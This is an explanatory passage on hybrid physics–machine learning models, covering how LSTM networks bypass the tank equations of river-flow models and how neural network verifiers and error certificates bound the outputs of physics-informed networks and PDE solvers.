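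As with R², a perfect forecast scores 1 and always guessing the average scores 0. If the observed flows on three days are 1, 2 and 6 mm, their average is 3 mm and their squared differences from it add up to 14. Forecasts of 1, 3 and 5 mm have squared errors that add up to 2, so the NSE is 1 − 2/14, or about 0.86.

### One network, three sets of equations

In *To bucket or not to bucket*, Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024) attached the same kind of LSTM to three sets of tanks. The first was SHM, and the second was a single tank, or bucket. The third was deliberately nonsensical, with rain flowing first into the slow groundwater tank, then into the intermediate tank, then up into the soil, and from there to the river. The table gives the median NSE across 669 British basins for years outside the training period.

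| Equations | Fixed parameters | Parameters reset daily by the LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| SHM | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Single bucket | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Nonsense | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| None (LSTM alone) | – | 0.87 |

The network added more when the equations were worse. The nonsense hybrid, in which water runs the wrong way, predicted better than SHM with fixed parameters in 60% of basins, so choosing between those two by accuracy would usually have favored the nonsense hybrid. None of the hybrids matched the median accuracy of the LSTM alone.

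The single bucket shows why the equations had so little effect. The network can produce any flow Q from a tank that holds S just by outputting k = S/Q. The researchers let k range from 1 to 500 days, so a tank with 100 mm in it could release anything from 0.2 to 100 mm in a day. The balance does matter over longer periods, because only rain can replace water that has left the tank. But the network also set α, anywhere from 0 to 1.5, and so influenced how much water evaporated.

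The structure had some effect, since the nonsense hybrid scored lower than the others. Training pushed the draining times of its first two tanks down to the lowest values allowed, and wider limits might have raised its score. Grey Nearing of Google Research refereed an earlier version of the study, in which this hybrid scored only 0.71. He concluded in *Review of HESS Manuscript Titled "To Bucket or not to Bucket"* that a bad set of tanks can lose information, while a reasonable set adds none. He suspected that SHM did nothing in its hybrid and that the LSTM supplied all the information.

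The hybrid with SHM also failed more often, with an NSE below zero in 44 basins, against 3 for the LSTM alone. SHM with fixed parameters did badly in most of the same basins, which suggests faulty weather data. An LSTM can learn to correct for a rain gauge that reads too low, but a model that conserves water has to use the recorded rainfall.

### Measuring how much the network intervenes

Accuracy cannot show whether a hybrid predicts well because of its equations or in spite of them. *When physics gets in the way* (Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues, 2026) develops a way to measure this and applies it to the same three designs. If the tanks described a basin perfectly, the best parameters would be constant. The less accurately the tanks describe the basin, the more the network has to vary the parameters from day to day to compensate.

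The researchers measured this variation with *entropy*:

H = −∫ p(x)·log p(x) dx

Here p(x) describes how often each value x occurs. For values spread evenly over an interval of width w, the entropy H is log w, so lower entropy means less variation. A width of 1 gives 0, a width of 0.1 gives −2.3, and H falls towards minus infinity as the values approach a constant.

Álvarez Chaves and colleagues measured the entropy of the LSTM's hidden states, which are equal in number in every model and always lie between −1 and 1. They did not use the entropy of the tank parameters because it is hard to compare between models with different numbers of parameters. For example, two independent parameters that each vary over a width of 0.5 have a joint entropy of 2 × log 0.5, or −1.4. Adding a third that hardly moves, with a width of 0.01, lowers the total to −6.0, even though the first two vary as much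 as before. The equations have made the task easier if a hybrid's hidden-state entropy is lower than that of an LSTM without tanks, and harder if it is higher.

They first tried the measure on an artificial river whose equations they knew. They fed real rainfall from five basins into one tank with Q = S^1.2/24 and α = 0.8, and treated the calculated flow as the observations. Then they trained hybrids with different tanks on that flow. All the hybrids fitted it almost perfectly.

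With the true equations, the network kept the parameters almost constant and recovered the values 0.8, 1.2 and 24. Another hybrid had a tank that followed Q = S/k, with an overflow when it was full. To match the true flow below the overflow level, k must equal 24/S^0.2, which is 9.6 days when the tank holds 100 mm and 15.1 days when it holds 10 mm. The trained network varied k in this way, raising it at low flow and lowering it at high flow. A third hybrid had the true equation plus an unnecessary parameter, a minimum storage below which no water flows. Training drove that parameter to zero, which reduced the model to the true equation.

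The order of the entropies was sensible. The true equations had the lowest entropy, followed by the version with the extra parameter and then the plain LSTM. The tank with the wrong formula had a higher entropy than the LSTM, and a model with two such tanks had a higher one still. This was an easy test, however, because the data had no noise.

### Results from 671 rivers

On real British rivers, the equations usually made the task harder. Median entropy was lowest for the LSTM alone (−151.2), followed by the nonsense hybrid (−128.2), the SHM hybrid (−113.1) and the bucket hybrid (−111.0). The LSTM alone had the lowest entropy in 91% of basins. The SHM hybrid, whose equations a hydrologist would trust most, had the lowest in only 8 of the 671 basins, and the nonsense hybrid had the highest in one.

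These comparisons are harder to interpret than those on the artificial river, because the hybrids tested on real rivers were not all equally accurate. The nonsense hybrid's entropy may be low partly because its network left errors uncorrected.

Álvarez Chaves and colleagues also tried a looser combination, in which they ran the tank models with fixed parameters and gave their forecasts and tank levels to an LSTM as extra inputs. Accuracy came close to the plain LSTM's but did not exceed it. Oddly, output from the nonsense model lowered the LSTM's entropy in almost 80% of basins, while output from the other two made little difference overall, and the researchers do not know why.

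### How training took a model apart

Basin 73014 shows that a nonsensical structure can require less compensation than a sensible one. All the hybrids predicted the basin's flow about equally well, but the nonsense hybrid had the lowest entropy of any model for that basin and the SHM hybrid had the highest.

With fixed parameters, the nonsense model is a chain of three tanks, each of which delays and smooths the rain. After the water passes through the last one, the soil tank, the peaks in the predicted flow are much too flat. Training could not remove any tanks, but it could set parameters that stopped them from delaying and smoothing the water.

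In the first one, the slow groundwater tank, the network adjusted the draining time so that the water level stayed almost constant. Water still passed through, but the tank no longer filled in wet weather or emptied in dry weather, so the model in effect skipped it. The exception was a flood in January 2005, when the network changed the draining time sharply so that water from the tank could help match the flood's peak flow.

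The network bypassed the soil tank in a different way. With fixed parameters, s_max was 398.6 mm. If the soil holds 80 mm and β is 2, then 10 mm of incoming water produces an outflow of 10 × (80/398.6)², or 0.4 mm, and the soil keeps the rest. In the hybrid, s_max averaged only 83.5 mm and rose and fell with the soil's water level, s. When s_max equals s, the ratio s/s_max is 1 and all 10 mm leaves at once, whatever β is. The network made the remaining adjustments by moving β opposite to the outflow from the middle tank.

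The result was close to a single bucket with a short delay, because water still needed one time step to move from each tank to the next. The hybrid conserved water throughout, but training had removed each tank's intended role. It did this through the kind of compensation described earlier, using daily parameters instead of an added function.

The SHM hybrid is the more worrying case for anyone who has to approve such a model. SHM with fixed parameters already predicted this basin well, so the network had little to correct, but it still left the slow groundwater tank unused and sent most of the water through the fast one. The two models' flow curves were so similar that comparing them would not have revealed this internal change.

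Álvarez Chaves and colleagues also see a use for this. The artificial river showed that training can remove a part that a model does not need, so a hybrid that bypasses a tank may help hydrologists find a simpler description of the basin, though they would still have to look inside the model to see it.

### What the referees disputed

In their published referee report on the paper, Blougouras and Jiang (2025) objected that low entropy may only mean that the network can easily fit the flow by adjusting one parameter to compensate for another. They also questioned the paper's view of the tanks as an aid to the network, since hydrologists usually add a network to help the tanks. Many hydrologists value physical equations for what they reveal about soil or evaporation, even when the flow forecasts don't improve.

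A second, anonymous referee objected that the entropy depends on which parameters the network is free to vary. The referee also asked for training on observations other than flow, and for tests in unmeasured basins, where the model has no flow records to learn from. A network that has only memorised patterns should do worse in a basin it has never seen, so these tests could show whether the equations contribute something that the usual scores don't measure.

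In their *Author's response* (2025), Álvarez Chaves and colleagues declined to add unmeasured basins. They argued that the network learns to override the equations during training, so this should be studied in basins with data, and that they aimed to diagnose the models from the 2024 study. They ran a new experiment in which the network could vary only β in SHM, while the other seven parameters stayed constant. Accuracy was slightly better than with all eight fixed, and the entropy was higher than with all eight free. They attributed this to the network having to correct the whole model through a single parameter.

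They also named two basins where the structure seems to hold. In basin 85001, SHM scored 0.900 with fixed parameters and 0.923 in the hybrid, while the LSTM alone scored 0.921. The hybrid's entropy was also lower than the LSTM's (−133 against −119). Basin 94001 gave a similar result. The anonymous referee had opposed publishing the earlier version of the paper, and the editor accepted it after this reply.

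The referees were right that low entropy doesn't show that a model's structure is correct. The nonsense hybrid had the lowest median entropy of the three hybrids because its tanks were easy to bypass. The paper accepts this and advises hydrologists to plot the parameters as well, though the reply to the referee still treats low entropy as a sign of adequate physics. The experiment with β suggests that high entropy is ambiguous too, since entropy was highest when seven of the eight parameters were fixed and the network could alter the model least. Entropy measures how much the network is compensating, which is different from how much of the original structure survives. The direct evidence that training dismantled the tanks comes from the parameter plots, which the paper analyses in detail for only one real basin.

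### Giving the network fewer parameters to vary

Two years before the British study, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2022) warned in *Differentiable, learnable, regionalized process-based models with multiphysical outputs* against letting a network vary too many parameters over time. Because an LSTM is so powerful, they wrote, such a system "may revert to being an LSTM variant". They thought some parameters, such as the rate at which groundwater drains, should never change from day to day.

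Their own hybrid used HBV, the widely used tank model from which SHM derives. The network set each parameter once per basin, except for at most two that it varied daily. One controls how much rain runs off wet soil, and the other controls evaporation. Across 671 American basins, the median NSE was 0.694 with no daily changes and 0.715 with both parameters varying daily, compared with 0.72 for an LSTM. Daily variation added only 0.021, so most of the hybrid's accuracy came from parameters that stayed fixed for each basin.

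Those constants are harder to interpret than this suggests. The full version of the hybrid runs 16 copies of HBV side by side, each with its own parameters, and averages their flows. The network supplies 210 parameters in total. Limiting changes in the parameters over time makes it harder for training to bypass a tank on days when the tank worsens the fit, but a hydrologist who wants to know how the model represents a basin still has to interpret 16 sets of parameters.

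### Quantities that nobody trained on

A practical advantage of hybrids is that they calculate tank levels and evaporation as well as streamflow, so they can estimate quantities for which training used no data. In Feng and colleagues' hybrid, evaporation had a median correlation of 0.85 with satellite-based estimates, compared with 0.79 when all parameters were constant. Letting the network vary the evaporation parameter thus improved the evaporation estimates, even though the network was trained without evaporation data. The network may have compensated for a real physical process that the original equations ignore, seasonal change in vegetation.

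Acuña Espinoza and colleagues compared the soil tank in their SHM hybrid with soil moisture from ERA5-Land, a global reconstruction of land conditions. The median correlation was 0.86, the same as for SHM with fixed parameters. But the bucket hybrid scored 0.82 and the nonsense hybrid 0.85, so the high correlation is weak evidence that the SHM hybrid's soil tank still represents soil. Soil moisture closely follows rain and evaporation, which every model receives as inputs. Correlation also measures only whether two quantities rise and fall together, not whether the amounts agree.

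Even this advantage can be had without a hybrid. Lees and co-workers trained a probe to read soil moisture from the hidden states of a plain LSTM, and the probe's output had a correlation of 0.90 with the same data. Unlike a hybrid, though, the probe needs some soil data for training.

### Floods larger than any in training

Built-in physics should be an advantage in predicting rare floods, because a network has few examples of them to learn from. Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, tested this with Feng's design on 531 American basins. They trained the models only on years without a flood of the size expected once in five years, and tested them on years that had one.

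Over the whole test period, the LSTM had a median NSE of 0.75, the hybrid 0.71 and HBV alone 0.64. For floods expected less than once in 25 years, the errors of the LSTM and the hybrid differed by less than the errors of training runs that started from different random weights. The hybrid had slightly lower errors on the most extreme flows. But for the rarest floods, every model had errors close to 60%, so none was good enough to rely on.

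The hybrid's clearest advantage was that its forecasts had no upper limit. The LSTM's forecast is a weighted sum of its hidden states plus a constant. Since each state lies between −1 and 1, the forecast can never exceed a limit set by the trained weights. In this experiment the limit was 83.9 mm per day and the highest forecast was 78.9 mm, while a few of the observed floods exceeded 200 mm. The limit is a hard constraint that nobody chose and that real floods violate. Training on all the available floods would raise it but not remove it. The hybrid's tanks have no such limit, because water that enters them and does not evaporate must eventually flow out.

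HBV's tanks also lack a direct route from heavy rain to the river, and during intense storms the network pushed the runoff parameter to the edge of its allowed range without producing enough flow. In two Oregon basins, the rivers carried out more water during a flood than the records show falling as rain. Either the rain data were too low or old snow was melting in a way that HBV does not capture. A hybrid that conserves water cannot match such a flood unless it already has enough water in storage.

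### A true law and faulty rainfall data

Some hydrologists suspected that errors like these were the main reason tank models perform worse than LSTMs. Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process*. They used a *mass-conserving LSTM*, a network that must account for all the rain it receives but has none of the usual tanks. Each day it moves water among its internal cells and releases some to the river. A few cells collect water that never reaches the river, for example because it evaporates or sinks into deep rock.

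The researchers used two US rainfall datasets, Daymet and NLDAS, whose long-term totals differ. Daymet probably overestimates rain in the eastern United States. The table gives the median NSE.

| Rainfall data | LSTM | Mass-conserving LSTM | Conceptual model with tanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daymet | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| NLDAS | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

Frame and colleagues conclude that enforcing the balance reduces accuracy slightly. The NSE gap of 0.01 with Daymet is within the margin of error. The loss is clearer in a different measure, the amount of information the forecasts carry about the observed flow, which falls from 0.40 to 0.37 with Daymet and from 0.39 to 0.37 with NLDAS. With Daymet, the conceptual model's NSE was 0.12 below the LSTM's, and the conservation law can account for about a twelfth of that difference.

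The design probably reduced the effect of the faulty data. When recorded rain is too high, the mass-conserving LSTM can send the surplus to the cells that never drain into the river. It cannot create water when recorded rain is too low, so a dataset that underestimated rain might have done more harm.

This result helps to explain the British one. Requiring a model to conserve water reduces its accuracy only slightly, so getting round that rule in training would improve accuracy little. The larger loss comes from everything else that hydrologists fix in a tank model, such as the number of tanks, their order and the formulas for how they drain. Training overrode these other constraints in basin 73014.

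### What "physics-constrained" tells an overseer

For these hybrids, the label guarantees the water balance. Whatever the weights or the weather, the tanks cannot send more water to the river than they have received, so the model cannot produce a flood from empty tanks after a month without rain. The guarantee applies to recorded rain, so it depends on the accuracy of the gauges, and the network may still determine how much water evaporates.

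A tank labelled "groundwater" may not behave like groundwater. In the nonsense hybrid for basin 73014, training made that tank irrelevant, so its level stayed almost steady. A water manager might mistake that steady level for a sign of dependable reserves. The manager also couldn't use the hybrid to test the effect of draining a wetland. In an ordinary tank model, the manager could lower s_max and run the model again, but the hybrid's network would overwrite that change the next day, using patterns it learned while the wetland was still there.

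An overseer can learn more by asking which parameters the network may change, how often, and within what limits. They can also retrain the model with those parameters held constant and see how much accuracy it loses. The British study suggests another test, replacing the equations with nonsensical ones and retraining, which needs no new data. If accuracy hardly falls, the original model's accuracy is not evidence that its equations describe the river.

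## What can be proved about a structured network

A proof covers every input in a stated set, whereas a test such as retraining a river model with nonsensical equations covers only the rivers and years tried. Software can already prove some properties of ordinary neural networks, so the question is how much more a known equation lets us prove about a structured one.

### How a verifier works

A verifier takes a trained network, a set of inputs and a property, such as "the growth rate never exceeds 0.5". It either proves the property for the whole set, finds an input that breaks it (a counterexample), or runs out of time.

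Many networks alternate weighted sums with a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Take a toy network with one input x between −1 and 1:

h₁ = max(0, x)
h₂ = max(0, −x)
μ = 0.3·h₁ + 0.3·h₂

The simplest method passes ranges through the layers. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so the method gives an upper bound of 0.6 on μ. This bound is too loose to prove the limit of 0.5, although μ never exceeds 0.3. The method doesn't account for h₁ and h₂ never both being large, because x cannot be positive and negative at once.

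Splitting the input range in half solves the problem. When x is between 0 and 1, h₂ is zero and μ is at most 0.3. The same reasoning applies to the other half.

Another solution is to bound h₁ and h₂ with straight lines instead of ranges. For these inputs, h₁ never rises above (x + 1)/2 and h₂ never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1, so μ ≤ 0.3 without splitting. Bounds from lines are not always this tight. At x = 0 the line for h₁ is at 0.5 while h₁ is 0, and such gaps build up over many layers. The best verifiers therefore propagate lines first, split the problem wherever the result is too loose, and repeat, a method called *branch and bound*.

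Splitting also limits the method. If each of n units could be either zero or active, there are 2ⁿ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. A verifier can usually discard most of them in large groups, but not always. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test networks that each encode a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in computer science. A verifier that was fast on every network could also solve every such puzzle quickly.

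### How far verification has come

The annual competition had 16 benchmarks in its main track in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and 24 in 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in that track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182. The table shows its results on seven benchmarks.

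| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 100% |
| Stability of a quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 | 80 | 100% |
| Power-grid planning | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 69 | 98.6% |
| Image recognition (VGG16) | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 100% |
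| Image recognition (vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 80% |

Progress in verification is clearest for the collision-avoidance networks. Early attempts to verify them took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 verification problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

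A network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. VGG16 has 138 million parameters, but each verification problem concerns small changes to one photograph, and some allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller but much harder to verify, even though their designers limited them to two or three layers to make verification possible. All 36 settled traffic-sign problems ended in a counterexample.

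Verifiers also make mistakes. The winner gave one wrong answer in the main track, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than any rival, but it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. The transformer benchmark's designers warn that the benchmark may not expose faulty verifiers, because they removed most cases with known counterexamples. Vibecheck, which came second, gave no wrong answers. Its two developers built it in two months, mostly by having Anthropic's Claude write the code, and few people would want to approve an aircraft based on such a program alone. The organisers eventually want to require each positive result to come with a proof that a small independent program could check.

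### What an equation adds to the property

When a system's dynamics are known, it is possible to prove something about every state of the system, whereas a proof that a classifier tolerates small changes to one photograph gives an overseer little information about the next photograph. The safety-certificate benchmark combines three parts into one network: the controller, the equations for how the system moves, and a learned function that marks states as safe or unsafe. The verifier must prove that every state marked safe obeys the safety limits and leads only to other states marked safe. If it succeeds, a modelled system that starts in the safe region can never leave it. Three tools settled all 12 problems, proving six and refuting six.

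Such proofs are feasible largely because physical systems often have few state variables. Dividing each of six variables into ten ranges gives a million boxes, which a computer can check one by one. For an image with 3,072 inputs, dividing each input into just two ranges gives 2³⁰⁷² boxes, too many to check this way.

The power-grid benchmark shows that equations can also help verify larger networks. One part of the model predicts how much each generator should produce, and a fixed part uses the laws of electricity to calculate how far the prediction exceeds the grid's limits. A verifier can then search for the worst violation over a range of electricity demand. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved that the violation stays within the tolerance in 62 of 69 cases and found counterexamples in six. Without the fixed equations, it could have bounded the predictions but not shown whether the grid could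 operate under them.

### Bounding an error without knowing the answer

A known equation has another use, which is to measure how wrong a prediction could be when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose a system follows dx/dt = f(x), and a PINN produces a curve x̂(t). The *residual* is the amount by which the curve misses the equation:

R(t) = dx̂/dt − f(x̂)

Anyone can calculate this from the network and the equation alone. Hillebrecht and Unger (2022), in *Certified machine learning*, turn it into a bound on the error E(t), the distance between the curve and the true solution. The error changes for two reasons. The equation stretches or shrinks whatever error already exists, at a rate of at most L, and the residual adds new error. Adding up both effects over time gives

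E(t) ≤ exp(L·t)·E(0) + ∫₀ᵗ exp(L·(t − s))·|R(s)| ds

If the starting value is exact and the residual never exceeds a constant r, this becomes

E(t) ≤ r·(exp(L·t) − 1)/L

When r = 0.01 and t = 5, the bound for L = 1 is 0.01 × (148.4 − 1), or about 1.47. For L = −1, it is 0.01 × (1 − 0.007), or about 0.01. By t = 10 the first bound has grown to 220, while the second never exceeds 0.01. Both networks satisfy their equations equally well, so the bounds differ only because the unstable equation (L = 1) amplifies old errors while the stable one (L = −1) damps them.

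The cooling tank and the bioreactor differ in the same way. With k = 0.5, the tank has L = −0.5, so a residual of 0.01 degrees per hour can cause an error of at most 0.02 degrees after ten hours. In the bioreactor, a growth rate of 0.2 and a dilution rate of 0.05 give L = 0.15. A residual of 0.01 g/L per hour can then cause an error of up to 0.23 g/L after ten hours, and the bound keeps growing exponentially.

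Hillebrecht and Unger's general theorem uses a *Lipschitz constant*, which measures how strongly f responds to a change in x but not whether the response pushes solutions apart or together. The constant is always positive, so the theorem cannot use the negative rate and gives the useless bound of 1.47 for the stable equation too. They prove a sharper version for linear systems, dx/dt = A·x, in which the rate can be negative but the whole bound is multiplied by a constant β.

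Hillebrecht and Unger write that β can be 1 whenever A is diagonalisable, but this is not true in general. For example, the system dx/dt = −x + 10y, dy/dt = −2y has a diagonalisable A. Every solution eventually decays, but some errors first grow at a rate of about 3.5, so an error bound certified with β = 1 would be too small. Using β = 1 is safe when A has perpendicular eigenvectors, and in the one-variable example they test.

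That example is dx/dt = −2x, solved up to t = 2 by a network with two hidden layers of four units each. The sharper bound was only slightly above the real error. If the residual were constant, the general theorem's bound would have been about 55 times as large as the sharper one.

Hillebrecht and Unger's harder example is a pendulum balanced on a moving cart, with four state variables and a network of four layers with 32 units each. The bound held throughout the test. They restarted it every 0.08 seconds, which stopped it from growing exponentially over the full four seconds. Most of the bound came from errors in the starting state that the equation could amplify, rather than from the residual. They suggest restarting from new measurements when L is large, as model predictive control already does.

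They give no running times, but they found evaluating the bound so slow that they trained another network to predict it, and the predicted bound is not guaranteed to hold. They also note that without a lower bound, nobody can tell how much a certificate overstates the error. *Reliable Error Estimation for PINNs* (2026) addresses this by deriving both lower and upper bounds.

### Why sampled residuals are not enough

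The bound requires a limit on the residual at every moment, but training lowers it only at chosen points. Suppose the residual is tiny except in a region that covers one hundred-thousandth of the domain. A test at ten thousand random points will miss that region entirely about 90% of the time.

Checking a physics-informed neural network (PINN) at sample points can miss large residuals. In *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Eiras, Bibi and colleagues (2024) examined a published PINN for diffusion–sorption, the spread of a pollutant through groundwater while some of it sticks to the soil. The largest squared residual they found rose from 0.0011 with 10,000 sample points to 21.09 with a million.

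Eiras and colleagues proved a bound on the residual instead of estimating it from samples. They took the linear bounds that verifiers use, extended them to a network's derivatives, then combined those bounds into one for the whole residual, splitting the domain up to two million times. The table gives squared residuals.

| Equation | Hidden layers × units | Largest in 10,000 samples | Largest in a million | Proved upper bound | Computing time |
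|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 8 × 20 | 0.0012 | 0.018 | 0.10 | 3 days |
| Schrödinger | 5 × 100 | 0.0007 | 0.0008 | 0.0056 | 14 days |
| Allen–Cahn | 6 × 40 | 10.74 | 10.76 | 10.84 | 8 days |
| Diffusion–sorption | 7 × 40 | 0.0011 | 21.09 | 21.34 | 28 days |

The verification times were measured on a laptop, and a larger computer would reduce them. They are still long for the Burgers network, which has only about 3,000 parameters and took 13 minutes to train. Verification is much harder here than checking a network on one photograph, because it covers the whole domain and involves second derivatives, which make the bounds looser.

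These bounds apply to the residual, and Eiras and colleagues do not claim a bound on the error of the solution. The two can differ greatly. The Allen–Cahn network's squared residual reaches almost 11 at some point, yet its average error is only 0.008. A tall, narrow spike in the residual adds little to the integral in Hillebrecht and Unger's formula. For instance, a residual of 100 that lasts 0.0001 hours adds about 0.01 to the error if the equation does not amplify or shrink that error much.

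Later work has tried to connect the residual to the error. *Trustworthy AI in numerics* (2025) computes rigorous bounds on the overall size of the residual instead of its peak, then uses known properties of the equation to convert them into bounds on the error. *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (2026) shows that a small residual does not in general guarantee a small error, and that the proof also needs some limit on how irregular the functions can be.

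### Trapping the solution between two curves

In *Learn and Verify*, Tanaka and Yatabe (2026) object that earlier certificates often estimate quantities such as L from sample points and ignore rounding errors, so they are not proofs that a machine can check. Hillebrecht and Unger warn that estimating L from too few points could invalidate their bound.

Tanaka and Yatabe avoid L. They train one network to approximate the solution and two more to produce a curve below it and a curve above it. The upper curve must start at or above the true starting value and always rise at least as fast as the equation requires at its own height, so the true solution can't cross it from below. The reverse conditions keep the lower curve from crossing above the solution.

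They check these conditions with *interval arithmetic*, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers and always rounds outwards. They divide the time span into 100 pieces and test the inequality on each piece. If the result is unclear, they cut the piece in half and try again. Training took about 4 to 20 minutes for networks with four hidden layers of 30 units, and the final check took a few seconds.

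One of their test problems was the logistic equation, a standard model of population growth:

du/dt = u·(1 − u/2), with u(0) = 0.5

In one problem, a population should rise towards 2. When the curves had to be within 0.016 of the approximation, at least 98% of attempts succeeded after enough training. At 0.008 the best success rate was 25%, and at 0.004 no attempt succeeded. In another problem, the solution rises to infinity at a time proved to lie between t = 1.9375 and t = 2.005.

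These results took much less time to compute than those of Eiras and colleagues, but the problems are also much easier, since each has one unknown that depends only on time. The method relies on one curve being above another, an idea that does not extend easily to systems with several interacting variables.

### When training fails

Ordinary PINN training often failed on the logistic equation, du/dt = u·(1 − u/2), though it looks easy. Training can fail by settling near the curve u = 0, which satisfies the equation exactly but has the wrong starting value. Tanaka and Yatabe found that they could prevent most failures by penalising solutions along which small errors would grow. Errors grow at u = 0 and shrink at u = 2, so the penalty pushes the network towards the right answer. If the system really were unstable, the penalty would push the network away from the right answer.

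A certificate would catch this failure. The flat curve has no residual, but its initial error is 0.5. With L = 1, Hillebrecht and Unger's bound on the error at t = 10 is about 11,000, while the real error is about 2. The bound is far too large to indicate the size of the real error, but it would not lead anyone to accept the flat curve.

Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021) found similar failures in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*. Their PINNs could learn how a substance drifts slowly along a line but failed when it drifted faster. The same kind of network succeeded when they raised the speed gradually during training, so it could represent the solution, but the physics penalty had made that solution hard to find. Adding correct knowledge to the loss as a soft constraint can therefore make training worse.

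### Certifying the answer instead of the network

All these methods analyse the network. Dovelos (2026), in *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers*, instead checks individual answers, without needing to know what produced them. The test problem is to find the electrical impedance when current flows from an electrode into heart tissue, as in a treatment for irregular heartbeats. The true value in the model is about 93.95 ohms.

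The method uses an old fact about electricity, that any guess at how current divides gives an upper bound on resistance, provided the guess conserves current. Suppose 1 amp divides between a 1-ohm and a 3-ohm resistor connected in parallel. If you guess that 0.7 amps go through the first and 0.3 through the second, the power is 0.7² × 1 + 0.3² × 3 = 0.76 watts. At 1 amp, power in watts equals resistance in ohms, so the guess gives an upper bound of 0.76 ohms. The true resistance is 0.75 ohms. A better guess gives a tighter bound, and a guess about voltages gives a lower bound in a similar way.

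A solver submits a voltage field and a current field, and Dovelos's checker confirms that the voltages match the specified boundary values and that the current is conserved exactly. It then calculates both bounds, including rounding errors. Engineers usually check such calculations by repeating them on finer grids and seeing whether the answers converge. Dovelos put five one-line bugs into a correct program, and all five versions passed that test. The checker caught all five bugs, including one that changed the impedance by only 0.2%.

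The same checker allows an unusually direct comparison between structured and unstructured networks. In one design, the network only chose how to combine a set of precomputed fields, so every output satisfied the boundary conditions and conserved current. Inside the training range, the proved intervals were at most 0.0021% wide. Outside it, they were 0.3% to 25% wide but still correct. Statistical error margins meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so in none of 14 tests outside the range.

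Another type of network, a Fourier neural operator, predicted the voltage freely at each point of a grid. Its bounds were also correct but too wide to be useful. Projecting its output onto the precomputed fields narrowed the bounds by a factor of 100 to 10,000, but they were still too wide. Dovelos had not tuned these networks, so better training might improve the results. The result still fits the engineers' case. The checker can handle any output but gives useful bounds only for accurate fields, and building in the physics helped to produce accurate fields.

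### Is the network worth certifying?

For many of these problems, an engineer could solve the equation with a standard numerical method. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) examined claims that machine learning does this better. Of 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard method, 60 had compared their network with a weak standard method. They recommend comparing methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, and choosing an efficient standard method.

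Eiras and colleagues mention that the diffusion–sorption network produces a solution in 0.0027 seconds, while a classical solver takes about 60 seconds, a speed-up of more than 10,000 times. But the two solutions aren't equally accurate. The network's squared residual reaches 21, and its average error is about 0.1 on a quantity fixed at 1 at one boundary.

Certification reduces the speed advantage further. Dovelos's faster checker takes 4% to 15% of the time needed to solve the problem from scratch. Even if the network's prediction took no time, producing a certified answer would be at most about 7 to 25 times as fast as running the solver, far less than 10,000 times. That speedup is still useful when a designer needs thousands of answers.

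### Stability by construction

Designers can avoid some checks after training by building in stability as a hard constraint, as Manek and Kolter (2019) did in *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models*. They use a function V(x) that behaves like energy: it is zero at a chosen resting point and positive everywhere else. If V always falls at a rate of at least α·V, the system must return to rest. An ordinary network f̂(x) proposes a motion, and the model corrects it:

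f(x) = f̂(x) − ∇V(x)·max(0, ∇V(x)·f̂(x) + α·V(x)) / ‖∇V(x)‖²

∇V is the direction in which V rises fastest. If the proposed motion already lowers V quickly enough, the maximum is zero and the motion is unchanged. Otherwise, the formula subtracts just enough motion along ∇V to make V fall at the required rate. V is also learned, and an input-convex network ensures that it has no local minima other than the global one.

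The cooling tank shows what this guarantee is worth. Recall the hybrid that predicted warming at 0.5x after an engineer halved k. Let V = x² and α = 0.2. Then ∇V = 2x, and the correction is

2x·(2x·0.5x + 0.2x²)/(4x²) = 0.6x

The corrected model is dx/dt = 0.5x − 0.6x = −0.1x, so the water now cools. The real insulated tank cools at a rate of 0.25x. If the water starts 40 degrees above room temperature, the corrected model predicts that it will be 36.2 degrees above after an hour, but the true figure is 31.2. The projection has made the forecast more accurate but also more believable, so an engineer who would have rejected the original might accept this one.

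*Recurrent equilibrium networks*, which Revay, Wang and Manchester describe in a 2023 paper of that name, extend the idea to systems that receive a stream of inputs. They guarantee *contraction*, which means that two copies of the model with different starting states converge when given the same inputs. Designers can also limit how much a change in the inputs can change the outputs. Training can freely adjust a set of numbers from which a formula calculates the weights, and the formula always gives a network with these properties.

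Contraction is useful because early errors shrink over time, as they do when L is negative. It is also a strong assumption about the world. If two bioreactors start with 1 and 2 g/L of cells, the gap between their concentrations widens while both cultures grow, and a contracting model cannot reproduce that.

### Known vehicle dynamics with a bounded correction

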